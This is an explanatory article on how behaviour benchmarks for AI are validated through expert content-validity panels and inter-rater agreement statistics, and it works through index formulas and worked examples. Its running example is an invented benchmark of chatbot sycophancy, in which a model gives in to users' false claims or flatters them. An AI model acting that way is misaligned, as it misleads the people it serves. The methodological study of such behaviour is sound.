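# Content-validity panels and inter-rater reliability in benchmarks for AI behaviour

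## What a behaviour benchmark measures and why experts and raters check it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Because every model gets the same cases, developers can compare the scores. Benchmarking developed around tests of ability, such as solving problems, translating sentences or writing programs that run. A behaviour benchmark tests conduct, such as whether a language model helps with harmful requests, flatters the person using it, or answers badly when someone mentions suicide.

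People have to judge behaviour such as flattery before a benchmark can score it. They decide what counts as flattery, write conversations that might draw it out, and mark which of the model's replies are flattering. Psychologists and educational testers have long relied on similar judgements, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their usual checks. In one, a panel of experts judges whether the test's contents suit the property being measured. In the other, several people score the same answers independently, and the developers calculate how far they agree. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the evaluation of generative AI a social science measurement problem because its concepts are, like "democracy" and "ideology", abstract, open to dispute and bound up with people.

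### From construct to score

Suppose a small team builds a benchmark to test whether a chatbot gives in to users' false claims. In each of its 50 test cases, a user states something untrue, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and presses the chatbot to agree. The team runs all 50 cases on two models and collects 100 responses. This example and any figures attached to it are invented.

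The team wants to measure a chatbot's readiness to give in. Measurement specialists call this a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that the team has to infer from what the chatbot writes. Each of the 50 test cases is an item, and what a model writes back is its response. The team also needs a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for judging responses. Under the rubric, raters might mark a response "gives in" if the chatbot affirms the false claim or withdraws a correct statement, and "holds" otherwise. Each of these marks is a safety label, and the team publishes the share of "gives in" labels as the model's score.

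In this chain, only the response has to come from the model under test. People are responsible for the other links, even where they hand some of the work to another language model. Developers most often skip the first choice, which is to decide what the construct means. Wallach and colleagues distinguish a broad "background concept", which includes all the meanings people attach to a word, from a "systematized concept", which is one explicit definition tied to things a person can observe. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A team might narrow that to particular groups and then to particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and count how often each pattern occurs. The team must also decide who does the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups have experience of being demeaned, and crowdworkers cost less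 but may need more training.

When developers go straight from the broad idea to the test, raters have to define the idea themselves. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, whose crowdworkers had only a high-level definition to work from. Some might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others might not, and either reading would be defensible.

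Turning labels into a score also requires judgement. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring of AIR 2024, a benchmark whose developers drew its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. A response scores 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal. The main published figure is the percentage of responses that score 1, so an ambiguous answer lowers it as much as a harmful one does. Treating the two alike is a decision about values.

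### How behaviour differs from arithmetic

A mathematics benchmark needs much less of this checking. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses it to illustrate its own version of the chain: the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems in a few words, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Education researchers do not agree on what mathematical reasoning is, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against treating a score on a set of problems as the general capability that users care about. But two people marking the answers will rarely differ, and the labels are correct apart from occasional errors in the answer key.

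When a benchmark measures behaviour, its labels are also in doubt. In the invented benchmark, anyone can check in an encyclopedia that a claim is false, but readers have to judge for themselves whether the chatbot gave in to it. Careful readers will disagree about whether the reply "That's a fair point, and plenty of people see it that way, although astronauts report otherwise" is tactful or gives in. Many other conversations have no right answer to look up. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that most research on sycophancy (the tendency of a language model to flatter and validate its user) has used topics with right and wrong answers, while people now also bring chatbots their relationship problems and moral dilemmas.

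Developers usually rely on a reference label, the single label they treat as correct for a response, in place of an answer key. It may be the majority verdict of several raters or a verdict they negotiated. It summarizes opinions, though people easily mistake it for an answer key. Wallach and colleagues warn that labels can be in common use even though no one has validated them.

Definitions are unsettled too. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways researchers measure sycophancy. Some give the model a description of the user and see whether its answers shift to fit. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, plant misleading keywords in the question, show the model an image that contradicts the text, or have a second language model do the judging. It is not obvious that these all measure the same thing. Batzner and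 colleagues also note that two researchers changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 drafts of one paper.

To define sycophancy as readers perceive it, Rehani and colleagues had 877 participants across three samples each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a list of statements. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and ended with eight statements in three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. The invented 50-item benchmark covers only uncritical agreement, and only on factual matters. A model could reject every false claim in it and still flatter its users excessively. The benchmark may be a good test of whether a model gives in to false claims, but as a test of sycophancy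 it would leave out most of the construct.

Safety benchmarks are also concerned with people getting hurt, which happens rarely and outside the test, whereas an arithmetic test records the errors themselves. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, distinguish the rate at which a model fails test items from the rate at which failures occur in use, which also depends on how often users encounter the situations in the items. Suppose a model mishandles 10% of a benchmark's crisis conversations. If the items resemble real crises, the model would give about one bad reply in 10,000 conversations on a service where one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and about one in 1,000 on a service where crises are ten times as common. Yu and colleagues likewise found that systems with similar scores could differ by an order of magnitude in the risk their deployment implies.

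### Two separate questions

The panel of experts and the group of raters answer different questions about the chain. Content validity is the degree to which the items and rubric are relevant to the construct and cover all of it. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, divide it into four parts, which carry over to the invented benchmark without much strain:

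- *Domain definition*: has the team spelled out what counts as a false claim and as giving in, in a way that specialists would accept?
- *Domain representation*: do the 50 items between them cover the ground, with medical claims as well as historical ones, and angry users as well as polite ones?
- *Domain relevance*: does each item belong? An item built on a claim that scholars still dispute would test something else.
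- *The development process*: did anyone review the items for accuracy and try them out before using them?

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond want the reviewers to be external, independent experts. A team that overlooked angry users when writing the items will probably overlook them again when reviewing its own list. An expert doesn't have to be an academic. Wallach and colleagues imagine asking members of the groups that a benchmark of demeaning text is about. They might notice that the developers forgot to include calling disabled people "inspirational". Panels commonly report their verdict as an index, such as the share of experts who rate an item relevant.

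Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same responses the same labels. It is one form of reliability, which *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines as the consistency of observed scores over replications of a measurement procedure. To replicate the labelling, the team has another qualified person label the same 100 responses using the same rubric. Researchers usually express the result as a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

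A benchmark can have either property without the other. Suppose the team wants a rule that raters can apply quickly, so it tells them to mark a response "gives in" whenever it contains an apology. Two raters will agree on all 100 responses, but they will also mark "I'm sorry, but the Wall is not visible from the Moon" as giving in. The score then measures politeness instead of the intended construct, despite the raters' perfect agreement.

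Suppose a panel has approved all 50 items, and the rubric tells raters to mark a response "gives in" if it is "too accommodating". One rater applies that only to outright agreement with the false claim. Another also applies it to any reply that opens with a compliment. The first finds that a model gave in on 8 of the 50 items, and the second finds 23. The labels are unusable even though the items are good, because the published score depends on which rater did the labelling.

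Low reliability limits how valid a score can be, but a score can be reliable without being valid. If labels vary more between raters than between responses, the score is a poor measure of any construct, however good the items are. Validity, unlike agreement, also depends on how a test is used. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond stress that developers validate the use of a test for a purpose, not the test itself. The same items can therefore support one published claim and fail to support another, as would happen if the makers of the invented benchmark relabelled it a test of sycophancy.

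### Why content evidence carries so much weight

Expert opinion of the items is only one source of evidence about validity. Convergent evidence shows that scores rise and fall with scores from other measures of the same or a similar construct. Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not track measures of different constructs too closely. Predictive evidence, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it to AI agents, shows that the score predicts how a system performs once people are using it.

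Developers of a test for job applicants can get strong predictive evidence by hiring people, waiting a year, and comparing their test scores with their job performance. Developers of behaviour benchmarks seldom have comparable evidence, because the harmful outcomes are rare, they happen in private conversations, and a chatbot's part in them is hard to establish. Yu and colleagues give the example of toxicity scores, which rate how offensive a text is. If a model's score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, since nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

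Convergent evidence looks easier to get because it needs only other benchmarks, but the method assumes that those benchmarks are already sound. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any have been through such a validation. They still ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and tested whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. The rankings were generally similar for capabilities such as reasoning, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content the correlations were often weak and some were negative. A shared scoring format (such as multiple choice or free text judged by a language model) predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14 respectively.

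Weak correlations like these are hard to interpret because one of two bias benchmarks may be faulty, or both may be sound but measure different things called "bias". For this reason, Desai and colleagues do not treat the low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed. To choose between the explanations, somebody has to read the items and compare them with a definition, which is what a content-validity panel does. A panel can also do this before any model has run and without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Experts' judgement of content is often the main evidence available for a behaviour benchmark, and sometimes the only evidence.

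This evidence is still fallible. The study included BBQ, a test of social bias made up of short multiple-choice questions. One item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", so any two people scoring against the key would agree every time. Yet BBQ's accuracy ranking of the models correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. An expert reading the item would recognise a stereotype about men and strength, and could reasonably rate it relevant to bias. The possibility that a wrong answer reflects bad reasoning emerged from the scores of dozens of models.

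## How a content-validity panel works and what its indices show

In a content-validity panel, several experts judge every item, for example whether the item about Maria and John at the gym is relevant to bias. The developers turn these judgments into indices that help them decide which items to keep. Nursing researchers and personnel psychologists developed most of the method for questionnaires and job tests, and a few teams have since run panels for AI benchmarks.

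Many psychologists still use the definition of content validity from *Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (Haynes and colleagues, 1995), which applies to every element of an instrument, not just its items. In *What Do You Think You Are Measuring?*, Koller, Levenson and Glück (2017) count the instructions and the response format among these elements. A benchmark's rubric is also an element, so the experts should rate its criteria along with the items. The common indices measure relevance rather than coverage, which is much harder to quantify.

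### The procedure

The developers first define the construct and divide it into parts. For the invented benchmark of 50 false claims, they might use the rubric's definition of giving in and list the subjects (history, medicine, science) and kinds of user (polite, angry, persistent) that the items should cover. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a 2018 primer for health and social researchers, repeats the psychologist Robert Guion's five conditions for any claim of content validity. Two of them are that the content has a generally accepted meaning and that its boundaries are unambiguous.

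Next they choose the experts. Lynn (1986) wanted at least three in *Determination and Quantification of Content Validity*, the paper that set the pattern for nursing research. Koller and colleagues want at least five, from different fields, including someone from outside the subject and someone who knows psychometrics (the theory of psychological measurement). For a benchmark of crisis conversations, that might mean clinicians, crisis-line workers, people who have been through a crisis and a test specialist. Koller and colleagues also cite the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional bodies, which require developers to describe fully how they selected the experts and collected their judgements. If a report says only that "experts reviewed the items", readers can't tell whether the panel knew anything about the construct.

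The experts then rate each item alone, usually on a four-point scale: not relevant, somewhat relevant, quite relevant, highly relevant. The scale has no midpoint, so experts can't give a neutral rating, and the developers count a 3 or a 4 as a judgment that the item is relevant. Experts rate clarity separately, because a relevant item may still be badly worded. In *Enhancing Content Validity Assessment With Item Response Theory Modeling*, Kreitchmann, Nájera and colleagues (2024) took some useful precautions when they asked people to rate items about conscientiousness. They showed the raters examples of relevant and irrelevant items for an unrelated trait (trouble sleeping) and repeated the definition of conscientiousness on every page. They also told raters that an item describing a careless person could be as relevant as one describing a careful person. A benchmark panel needs a similar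 warning, since some experts may rate an item lower because they dislike what the user in it says.

After the ratings, the developers ask the experts what is missing. They read the comments, rewrite or drop the weak items, and send the new version back for another round. Koller and colleagues have the experts meet to discuss the results after everyone has rated alone. In the Delphi method, which medical researchers often use, the exchange is in writing. Each expert sees a summary of the first round and may revise their answers, and the rounds stop when agreement reaches a level the organisers set in advance. With either method, the experts should rate individually before they confer, because otherwise all their ratings may reflect one person's opinion.

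### From votes to indices

The simplest index is the item-level content validity index, or I-CVI. If *A* of the *N* experts rate an item 3 or 4, then

I-CVI = A / N

Developers summarise the whole set with a scale-level index, the S-CVI, which comes in two forms:

S-CVI/Ave = the mean of the I-CVIs

S-CVI/UA = the number of items with an I-CVI of 1.00, divided by the number of items

"UA" stands for universal agreement. Suppose six experts rate the 50 invented items, and 30 items get six votes, 15 get five votes and 5 get three votes. The S-CVI/Ave is 0.90 and the S-CVI/UA is 0.60, so the same ratings look excellent by one method and poor by the other. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were using the two methods without acknowledging that there were two. Developers should also say at what stage they calculated the index. If the team drops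 the five items with three votes, the S-CVI/Ave rises to 0.94 even though the remaining items are unchanged.

The S-CVI/UA also falls as the panel grows. If each expert independently approves a good item 95% of the time, three experts will be unanimous on 86% of good items, six on 74% and ten on 60%. The average form stays near 0.95 whatever the panel's size. A team that reports only the S-CVI/UA therefore has a reason to keep its panel small.

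Counting votes discards the difference between a 3 and a 4. Aiken's V keeps it by rescaling the mean rating to run from 0 to 1:

V = (mean rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

An item rated 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 has the same I-CVI, 0.83, as an item rated 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, but V is 0.89 for the first and 0.61 for the second. If the experts could choose only between relevant and irrelevant, V and the I-CVI would be equal.

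Lawshe (1975), a personnel psychologist, asked a different question. American civil rights law had led courts to examine hiring tests, and employers needed to show that a test matched the job. Lawshe had each expert call an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary", and calculated a content validity ratio from the number *n* who chose "essential":

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The CVR is 1 when every expert says "essential", 0 when exactly half do and −1 when none do. Lawshe's question is stricter than the relevance question, because an expert may consider an item highly relevant and still think the test could omit it. In a benchmark of 50 similar items, hardly any item is essential on its own. The CVR is better suited to rubric criteria, because omitting one can change what a label means.

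Critics of the I-CVI objected that some agreement comes about by luck. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, responded with an adjusted index, k\*, modelled on the kappa statistic for agreement between raters:

k\* = (I-CVI − p) / (1 − p), where p = C(N, A) × 0.5^N

Here *p* is the probability that exactly *A* of the *N* experts would approve the item if each decided by a coin toss, and C(N, A) is the number of ways to pick *A* experts out of *N*. Six experts can vote in 64 ways. Six of those have exactly five approvals, so *p* is 6/64, or 0.094, and k\* is (0.833 − 0.094) / (1 − 0.094) = 0.82. Fifteen have exactly four approvals, so *p* is 0.234 and k\* is 0.56 (or 0.57 if the I-CVI is first rounded to 0.67). The CVR column below treats the same votes as votes for "essential".

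| Votes out of six | I-CVI | p | k\* | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.094 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.234 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The bottom row shows a weakness in k\*. A three–three split is the most likely result of six coin tosses, so an index that removed the effect of chance should be zero there, but k\* is 0.27. This happens because k\* subtracts *p*, the probability of one particular count of votes, whereas an expert tossing a coin would approve half of all items. Subtracting 0.5 instead gives (I-CVI − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), which equals the CVR. In larger panels, *p* is also so small that k\* hardly differs from the I-CVI. With eight votes out of ten, k\* is 0.79 and the I-CVI is 0.80.

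### What a larger panel buys

We can also compare panels of different sizes by supposing that each expert votes by tossing a coin. Three such experts would unanimously approve 12.5% of items, and six would give at least five approval votes to 10.9%. If all 50 items were worthless, a panel of three that required unanimity would pass about six of them, and a panel of six that allowed one dissent would pass five or six. The larger panel is therefore hardly better at keeping out bad items.

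A panel of six that requires five votes keeps more good items than a panel of three that must be unanimous. If each expert recognises a good item nine times out of ten, the panel of three will approve it 73% of the time and the panel of six 89% of the time. Out of 50 good items, the panel of three would reject about 14 and the panel of six about 6. A panel of ten that requires eight votes keeps more good items than either, 93%, and passes fewer worthless ones, 5.5%.

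The usual thresholds depend on panel size for this reason. Lynn required unanimity from panels of up to five. For panels of six or more, Lynn allowed some dissent but set a minimum I-CVI of 0.78, which means five votes out of six, seven out of nine or eight out of ten. For whole scales, researchers commonly look for an S-CVI/Ave of 0.90 or an S-CVI/UA of 0.80. Polit, Beck and Owen graded k\* as fair from 0.40, good from 0.60 and excellent above 0.74.

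These standards can conflict. When four of five experts approve an item, the I-CVI is 0.80 and k\* is 0.76. The item fails Lynn's rule but is rated excellent on Polit, Beck and Owen's scale. If five experts voted by coin toss, an item would get at least four approvals 19% of the time, so Lynn's stricter rule seems better for a panel that small. A team that reports "acceptable" content validity needs to state the threshold and the number of experts, because the term means very little without them.

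Real experts are more likely to be too lenient than to vote at random. If each of six experts approved 80% of items regardless of quality, 66% of worthless items would get at least five votes. Neither k\* nor the CVR corrects for such leniency, since both assume that an uninformed expert approves half the items.

### Lawshe's table and a mistaken cutoff

Lawshe published a table of the lowest CVR that a panel of each size should accept. His colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated the values, but neither man recorded the method, and both had died by the time anyone tried to reconstruct it. The required CVR falls as panels grow, except that it rises from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, suspected that the rise was an error, perhaps a typesetter's, and produced a smoother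 table with mostly lower values.

Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, showed that the original was sound. They calculated the exact probability of each number of votes from coin-tossing experts and found the smallest number that would occur at most 5% of the time. The rise from eight experts to nine is real, because votes come in whole numbers: seven out of eight gives a CVR of 0.75, and eight out of nine gives 0.78. Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function, which left them one vote short for every panel size, and had omitted a standard correction from their approximation. Under their table, seven votes out of nine are enough, although coin tossers would reach seven about 9% of the time. These are some of the exact values from Ayre and Scally:

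| Experts | "Essential" votes needed | CVR at that vote | Probability from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.019 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.021 |

An item needs ten votes to pass whether the panel has twelve or thirteen experts. A panel of four can't pass any item at this standard, because four people voting by coin toss would all vote in favour 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

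Authors still get these values wrong. Song, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)*, built a questionnaire on how well university staff understand and use AI. They cite Ayre and Scally for a minimum CVR of 0.49 with five experts, but the correct figure is 1.00. Lawshe's original value for fifteen experts is 0.49, so someone may have read the wrong row. With five experts, the two highest possible CVRs are 1.00 and 0.60, so a cutoff of 0.49 accepts items with only four votes, and the true error rate is 19% instead of the intended 5%.

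The panel had other weaknesses. It consisted of four people and ChatGPT, which Song and colleagues added because earlier studies had often used five experts. They compared the mean CVR of 0.58 with a cutoff that applies to single items, but the mean can be that high even when most of the panel thought several items dispensable. For relevance and clarity they used a three-point scale and counted the middle option, "needs minor revision", as approval. A rater who chose at random would approve two-thirds of the items on average, and five such raters would give an item at least four votes, enough to clear the study's I-CVI cutoff of 0.70, 46% of the time.

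Song and colleagues also dropped 13 of their 43 items and split others that combined several ideas, which left 39. At least nine of the 39 must have come from splitting, and the researchers report no second round of ratings for the new wordings. The panel's figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, although the questionnaire has other evidence behind it, including answers from 269 people, most of them academic staff, which the researchers used to test its structure and cut it to 23 items.

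### High ratings and missing content

Suppose all 50 false claims in the invented benchmark were about history. Every expert could rate every item 4, and both forms of the S-CVI would be 1.00, even though the benchmark contained no medical claims. An index computed from ratings of individual items can't show whether items are missing. Dropping low-rated items can also make coverage worse if the unusual items are the ones the panel disagrees about.

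The obvious remedy is to have the experts judge coverage separately. One of Guion's conditions is that qualified judges must agree that the items adequately sample the domain. Reviewers of health questionnaires who follow the COSMIN guidelines do something similar. *Content validity of measures in early numeracy in children*, which followed these guidelines to review tests of young children's number skills, used ten criteria, five on relevance, four on whether the children could understand the test, and one on comprehensiveness. Koller and colleagues describe the Table of Specification, a procedure in which experts estimate how well the whole set of items represents the construct and comment on it.

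Even then, experts mostly respond to the items they are shown. Someone who has just read 50 polite users arguing about history may not think of an angry user asking about vaccines. Developers can reduce this effect by asking the experts to list the situations they expect to find before showing them any items. They can also show the experts the table of subjects and kinds of user from the first step, with the number of items in each cell, so that empty cells are visible. Both remedies depend on the panel's range of expertise. If all six experts are historians, they may still not mention the medical claims.

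Developers can also use a panel's judgments to form hypotheses about a questionnaire's structure. Koller and colleagues had a panel assign the items of a wisdom questionnaire to the dimensions they seemed to measure. They then tested the resulting hypotheses on answers from 1,215 people and found evidence of five subdimensions that exploratory statistics alone had not revealed.

### Whether expert agreement is evidence of validity

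In *Content validity is naught*, Beckstead (2009) made the more radical objection that indices of this kind do not establish validity at all. There is a good case for this view. An I-CVI of 1.00 from a six-person panel shows only that all six experts judged the item relevant. Validity concerns what one may conclude from a score, and the panel rates the items before there are any scores. The six experts can also share a mistaken theory of the construct, and adding a seventh who shares it would increase the number who agree without correcting the mistake.

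Defenders such as Sireci and Faulkner-Bond can reply that they treat content as only one of several sources of evidence. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight the experts' ratings deserve. If developers could learn nothing from the ratings about how items perform in use, the ratings would be poor evidence even when combined with other sources.

Kreitchmann and colleagues had eight people with doctorates in psychology rate 120 personality items. Ninety-six came from a pool written to measure conscientiousness, and the other 24 had been written for different traits. They also used 871 students' answers to the conscientiousness items to calculate each one's factor loading, a measure of how closely answers to that item track the general trait. The experts' I-CVIs explained 44% of the variance in whether an item came from the conscientiousness pool and 34% of the variance in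 the loadings.

So the experts could partly predict the items' loadings from reading them. But their ratings left about two thirds of the variation in the loadings unexplained, so they could not replace data. Conscientiousness is also a favourable case, because psychologists have studied it for decades and largely agree on its definition. Sycophancy in chatbots has a much shorter research history and no comparably agreed definition.

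### Experts who can't tell the difference

The ordinary indices give every expert an equal vote, though experts differ in severity and in how well they separate relevant items from irrelevant ones. Kreitchmann and colleagues estimated both with item response theory, a family of models that testers normally use to describe how people answer questions. They turned it around, so that the experts took the place of the questions and the items took the place of the people. In their model, the probability that an expert gives an item a rating of *k* or higher is

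P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where θ is the item's relevance, as the model infers it from all the ratings. The value *b* is the relevance at which this expert becomes more likely than not to give at least a *k*, so a severe expert has high values of *b*. The value *a* is the expert's discrimination. When *a* is large, a small increase in relevance moves the expert sharply towards a higher rating, and when it is near zero the ratings have almost nothing to do with relevance.

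They fitted the same model to ratings from 13 people without a psychology degree. Discrimination averaged 2.91 among the psychologists and 1.73 among the others, and the weakest psychologist (2.10) scored above the average non-expert. The non-experts ranged from 0.65 to 2.58, so a few were as good as some of the psychologists. Together, the 13 non-experts produced relevance scores almost as reliable as those of the eight psychologists (0.90 against 0.92). This suggests that a benchmark team that can't find many specialists may get usable ratings from a larger group of careful lay people if it gives them a clear definition.

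The model's relevance scores explained 57% of the variance in whether items belonged to the trait and 45% of the variance in the loadings, compared with 44% and 34% for the I-CVI. Aiken's V, which can be calculated by hand, explained 51% and 38%. But the model needs many ratings. Kreitchmann and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to small sets of items, and that estimation becomes difficult when experts rate nearly every item as highly relevant. A panel of six experts rating 50 well-made items could face both problems.

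A small team can use irrelevant items without adopting the model. It might mix ten control items into the 50, such as requests for dangerous instructions, which test refusal rather than responses to false claims. An expert who rates seven of the ten as relevant to giving in has misunderstood the definition or stopped reading. The team should decide beforehand how to handle such experts, or it may be tempted to exclude only those who disliked its items. The controls also show how lenient the whole panel is, which neither k\* nor the CVR measures. They shouldn't be too obviously irrelevant, because an item about bomb-making will catch an inattentive expert but won't show whether the panel can tell giving in from politeness.

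### Rating items against rival definitions

In a stricter test, raters compare each item with the definitions of neighbouring constructs as well as its own. *Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, 2019) says an item needs both definitional correspondence, which is how well it matches the intended definition, and definitional distinctiveness, which is how much better it matches that definition than the others. The I-CVI gives evidence only of correspondence.

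Colquitt and colleagues give criteria for two established methods. In Anderson and Gerbing's 1991 method, raters assign each item to the definition that fits it best. The developers subtract the number of raters who chose the most common alternative from the number who chose the intended definition, then divide by the total number of raters. If four of six raters choose the intended definition, "giving in", and two choose "politeness", the result is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. In Hinkin and Tracey's 1999 method, raters score every item against every definition, and the developers test whether the intended definition gets a significantly higher mean score than the others. This takes longer, but it can identify an item that fits two definitions equally well, whereas sorting forces raters to choose one.

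An expert who rates the item about Maria and John against both social bias and "drawing only those conclusions that the text supports" may well score it high on both, and the developers would then learn of the overlap with reasoning before testing any models. The invented benchmark has the same problem. A chatbot may agree that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon because the user pressed it, or because it holds the same false belief. An expert who compared this item with a definition of factual ignorance might suggest asking the question once without pressure, to establish what the chatbot answers on its own.

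Akben and Coyne (2026), in *Measuring AI Leadership*, used the method on a large scale for a questionnaire about how managers lead teams that work with AI. They wrote 180 items for 36 kinds of behaviour. Paid online raters with doctorates and work experience rated from 1 to 7 how well each item matched its own definition, those of two to five established constructs, and those of related behaviours in the questionnaire. To pass, an item had to score highest on its own definition, with an average of at least 5, and be statistically distinguishable from the established constructs. Of the 180 items, 174 passed. In a later survey of managers, 177 of the 180 grouped most strongly with the other items for the same behaviour, which suggests that the raters had understood the differences.

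The pass rate describes the items after revision, which is a normal part of how a panel works. Akben and Coyne had rewritten two groups of items after an earlier round and tested them on new raters, and the 174 includes the rewritten versions. Akben and Coyne also used comparisons between their own 36 behaviours only as diagnostics, so an item could pass even if it matched a related behaviour's definition equally well. A sycophancy benchmark validated this way might have items that raters can tell apart from ordinary politeness, with no guarantee that its items for uncritical agreement differ from its items for flattery.

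## How agreement on safety labels is computed and interpreted

Even when a panel has approved every item in a benchmark, raters may apply the rubric differently. The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of responses to which both raters gave the same label. If two raters mark 100 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe and differ on ten of them, raw agreement is 0.90.

Two raters would agree on some labels even if neither read the responses. If they chose each label by tossing a coin, they would match on about half the responses. If each instead labelled seven of 100 responses unsafe at random and the rest safe, they would match on about 87. Statisticians have proposed many coefficients that try to allow for this chance agreement. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a comparison of 43 measures for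 unordered categories alone.

### Correcting for chance

The best-known coefficients share one formula. Let "observed" be the raw agreement and "expected" the agreement that chance alone would produce. The most the raters could have improved on chance is 1 − expected, and the improvement they made is observed − expected. Dividing what they achieved by what was possible gives

coefficient = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

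The result is 1 when the raters agree on every response, 0 when they do no better than chance and negative when they do worse. The same quantity can be written in terms of disagreement, which is often easier to think with:

coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If raters differ on 10 responses where chance would have made them differ on 50, the coefficient is 0.80.

Observed agreement is counted directly from the labels, but expected agreement depends on how one assumes raters would label items by chance, and the coefficients differ in that assumption.

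Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters. Cohen imagined each rater keeping their own rate of "unsafe" labels but handing the labels out without regard to the responses. If the first rater calls a share p1 of the responses unsafe and the second a share p2, then

expected (Cohen) = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. For each response, one takes the share of pairs of raters who agree (one pair in three, if two raters say "unsafe" and one says "safe") and averages these shares over all responses. Expected agreement comes from the pooled labels. If p is the share of all labels that are "unsafe", then

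expected (Fleiss) = p² + (1 − p)²

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against using the name "Cohen's kappa" for a coefficient with a pooled baseline. The two kappas differ when one rater is more severe than the other. In the invented benchmark of false claims, one rater found that a model gave in on 8 of the 50 items and another found that it gave in on 23. If the 8 are all among the 23, raw agreement is 0.70, Cohen's kappa is 0.37 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.30. Cohen's kappa is higher because it uses each rater's own rate, which gives a lower expected chance agreement than the pooled rate. Hayes and Krippendorff object that a consistent difference in severity should not raise a measure of reliability, because it is evidence that the labels depend on the rater.

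Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It puts all the labels into one pool and takes as its baseline how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ. For two raters and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a formula that amounts to

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × m / (u × s)

where n is the total number of labels, m is the number of responses on which the raters differ, and u and s are the numbers of "unsafe" and "safe" labels. The n − 1 is there because nobody can draw the same label twice. It makes alpha slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa in small sets, and the gap closes as the set grows. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language researchers, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and no gaps. That is a slip, since it is Scott's pi that alpha approaches. For the two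 raters who found 8 and 23, alpha is 0.31.

Brennan and Prediger's coefficient has the simplest baseline. If the rubric offers K labels, expected agreement is 1/K, as if raters guessed among them with equal probability. Hayes and Krippendorff count at least five reinventions of this coefficient, whose other names include S and the G-index. They dislike it because labels that nobody uses affect its value. With two labels and a raw agreement of 0.90, the coefficient is 0.80. If the developers add a third label, "unclear", that no rater ever chooses, it rises to 0.85.

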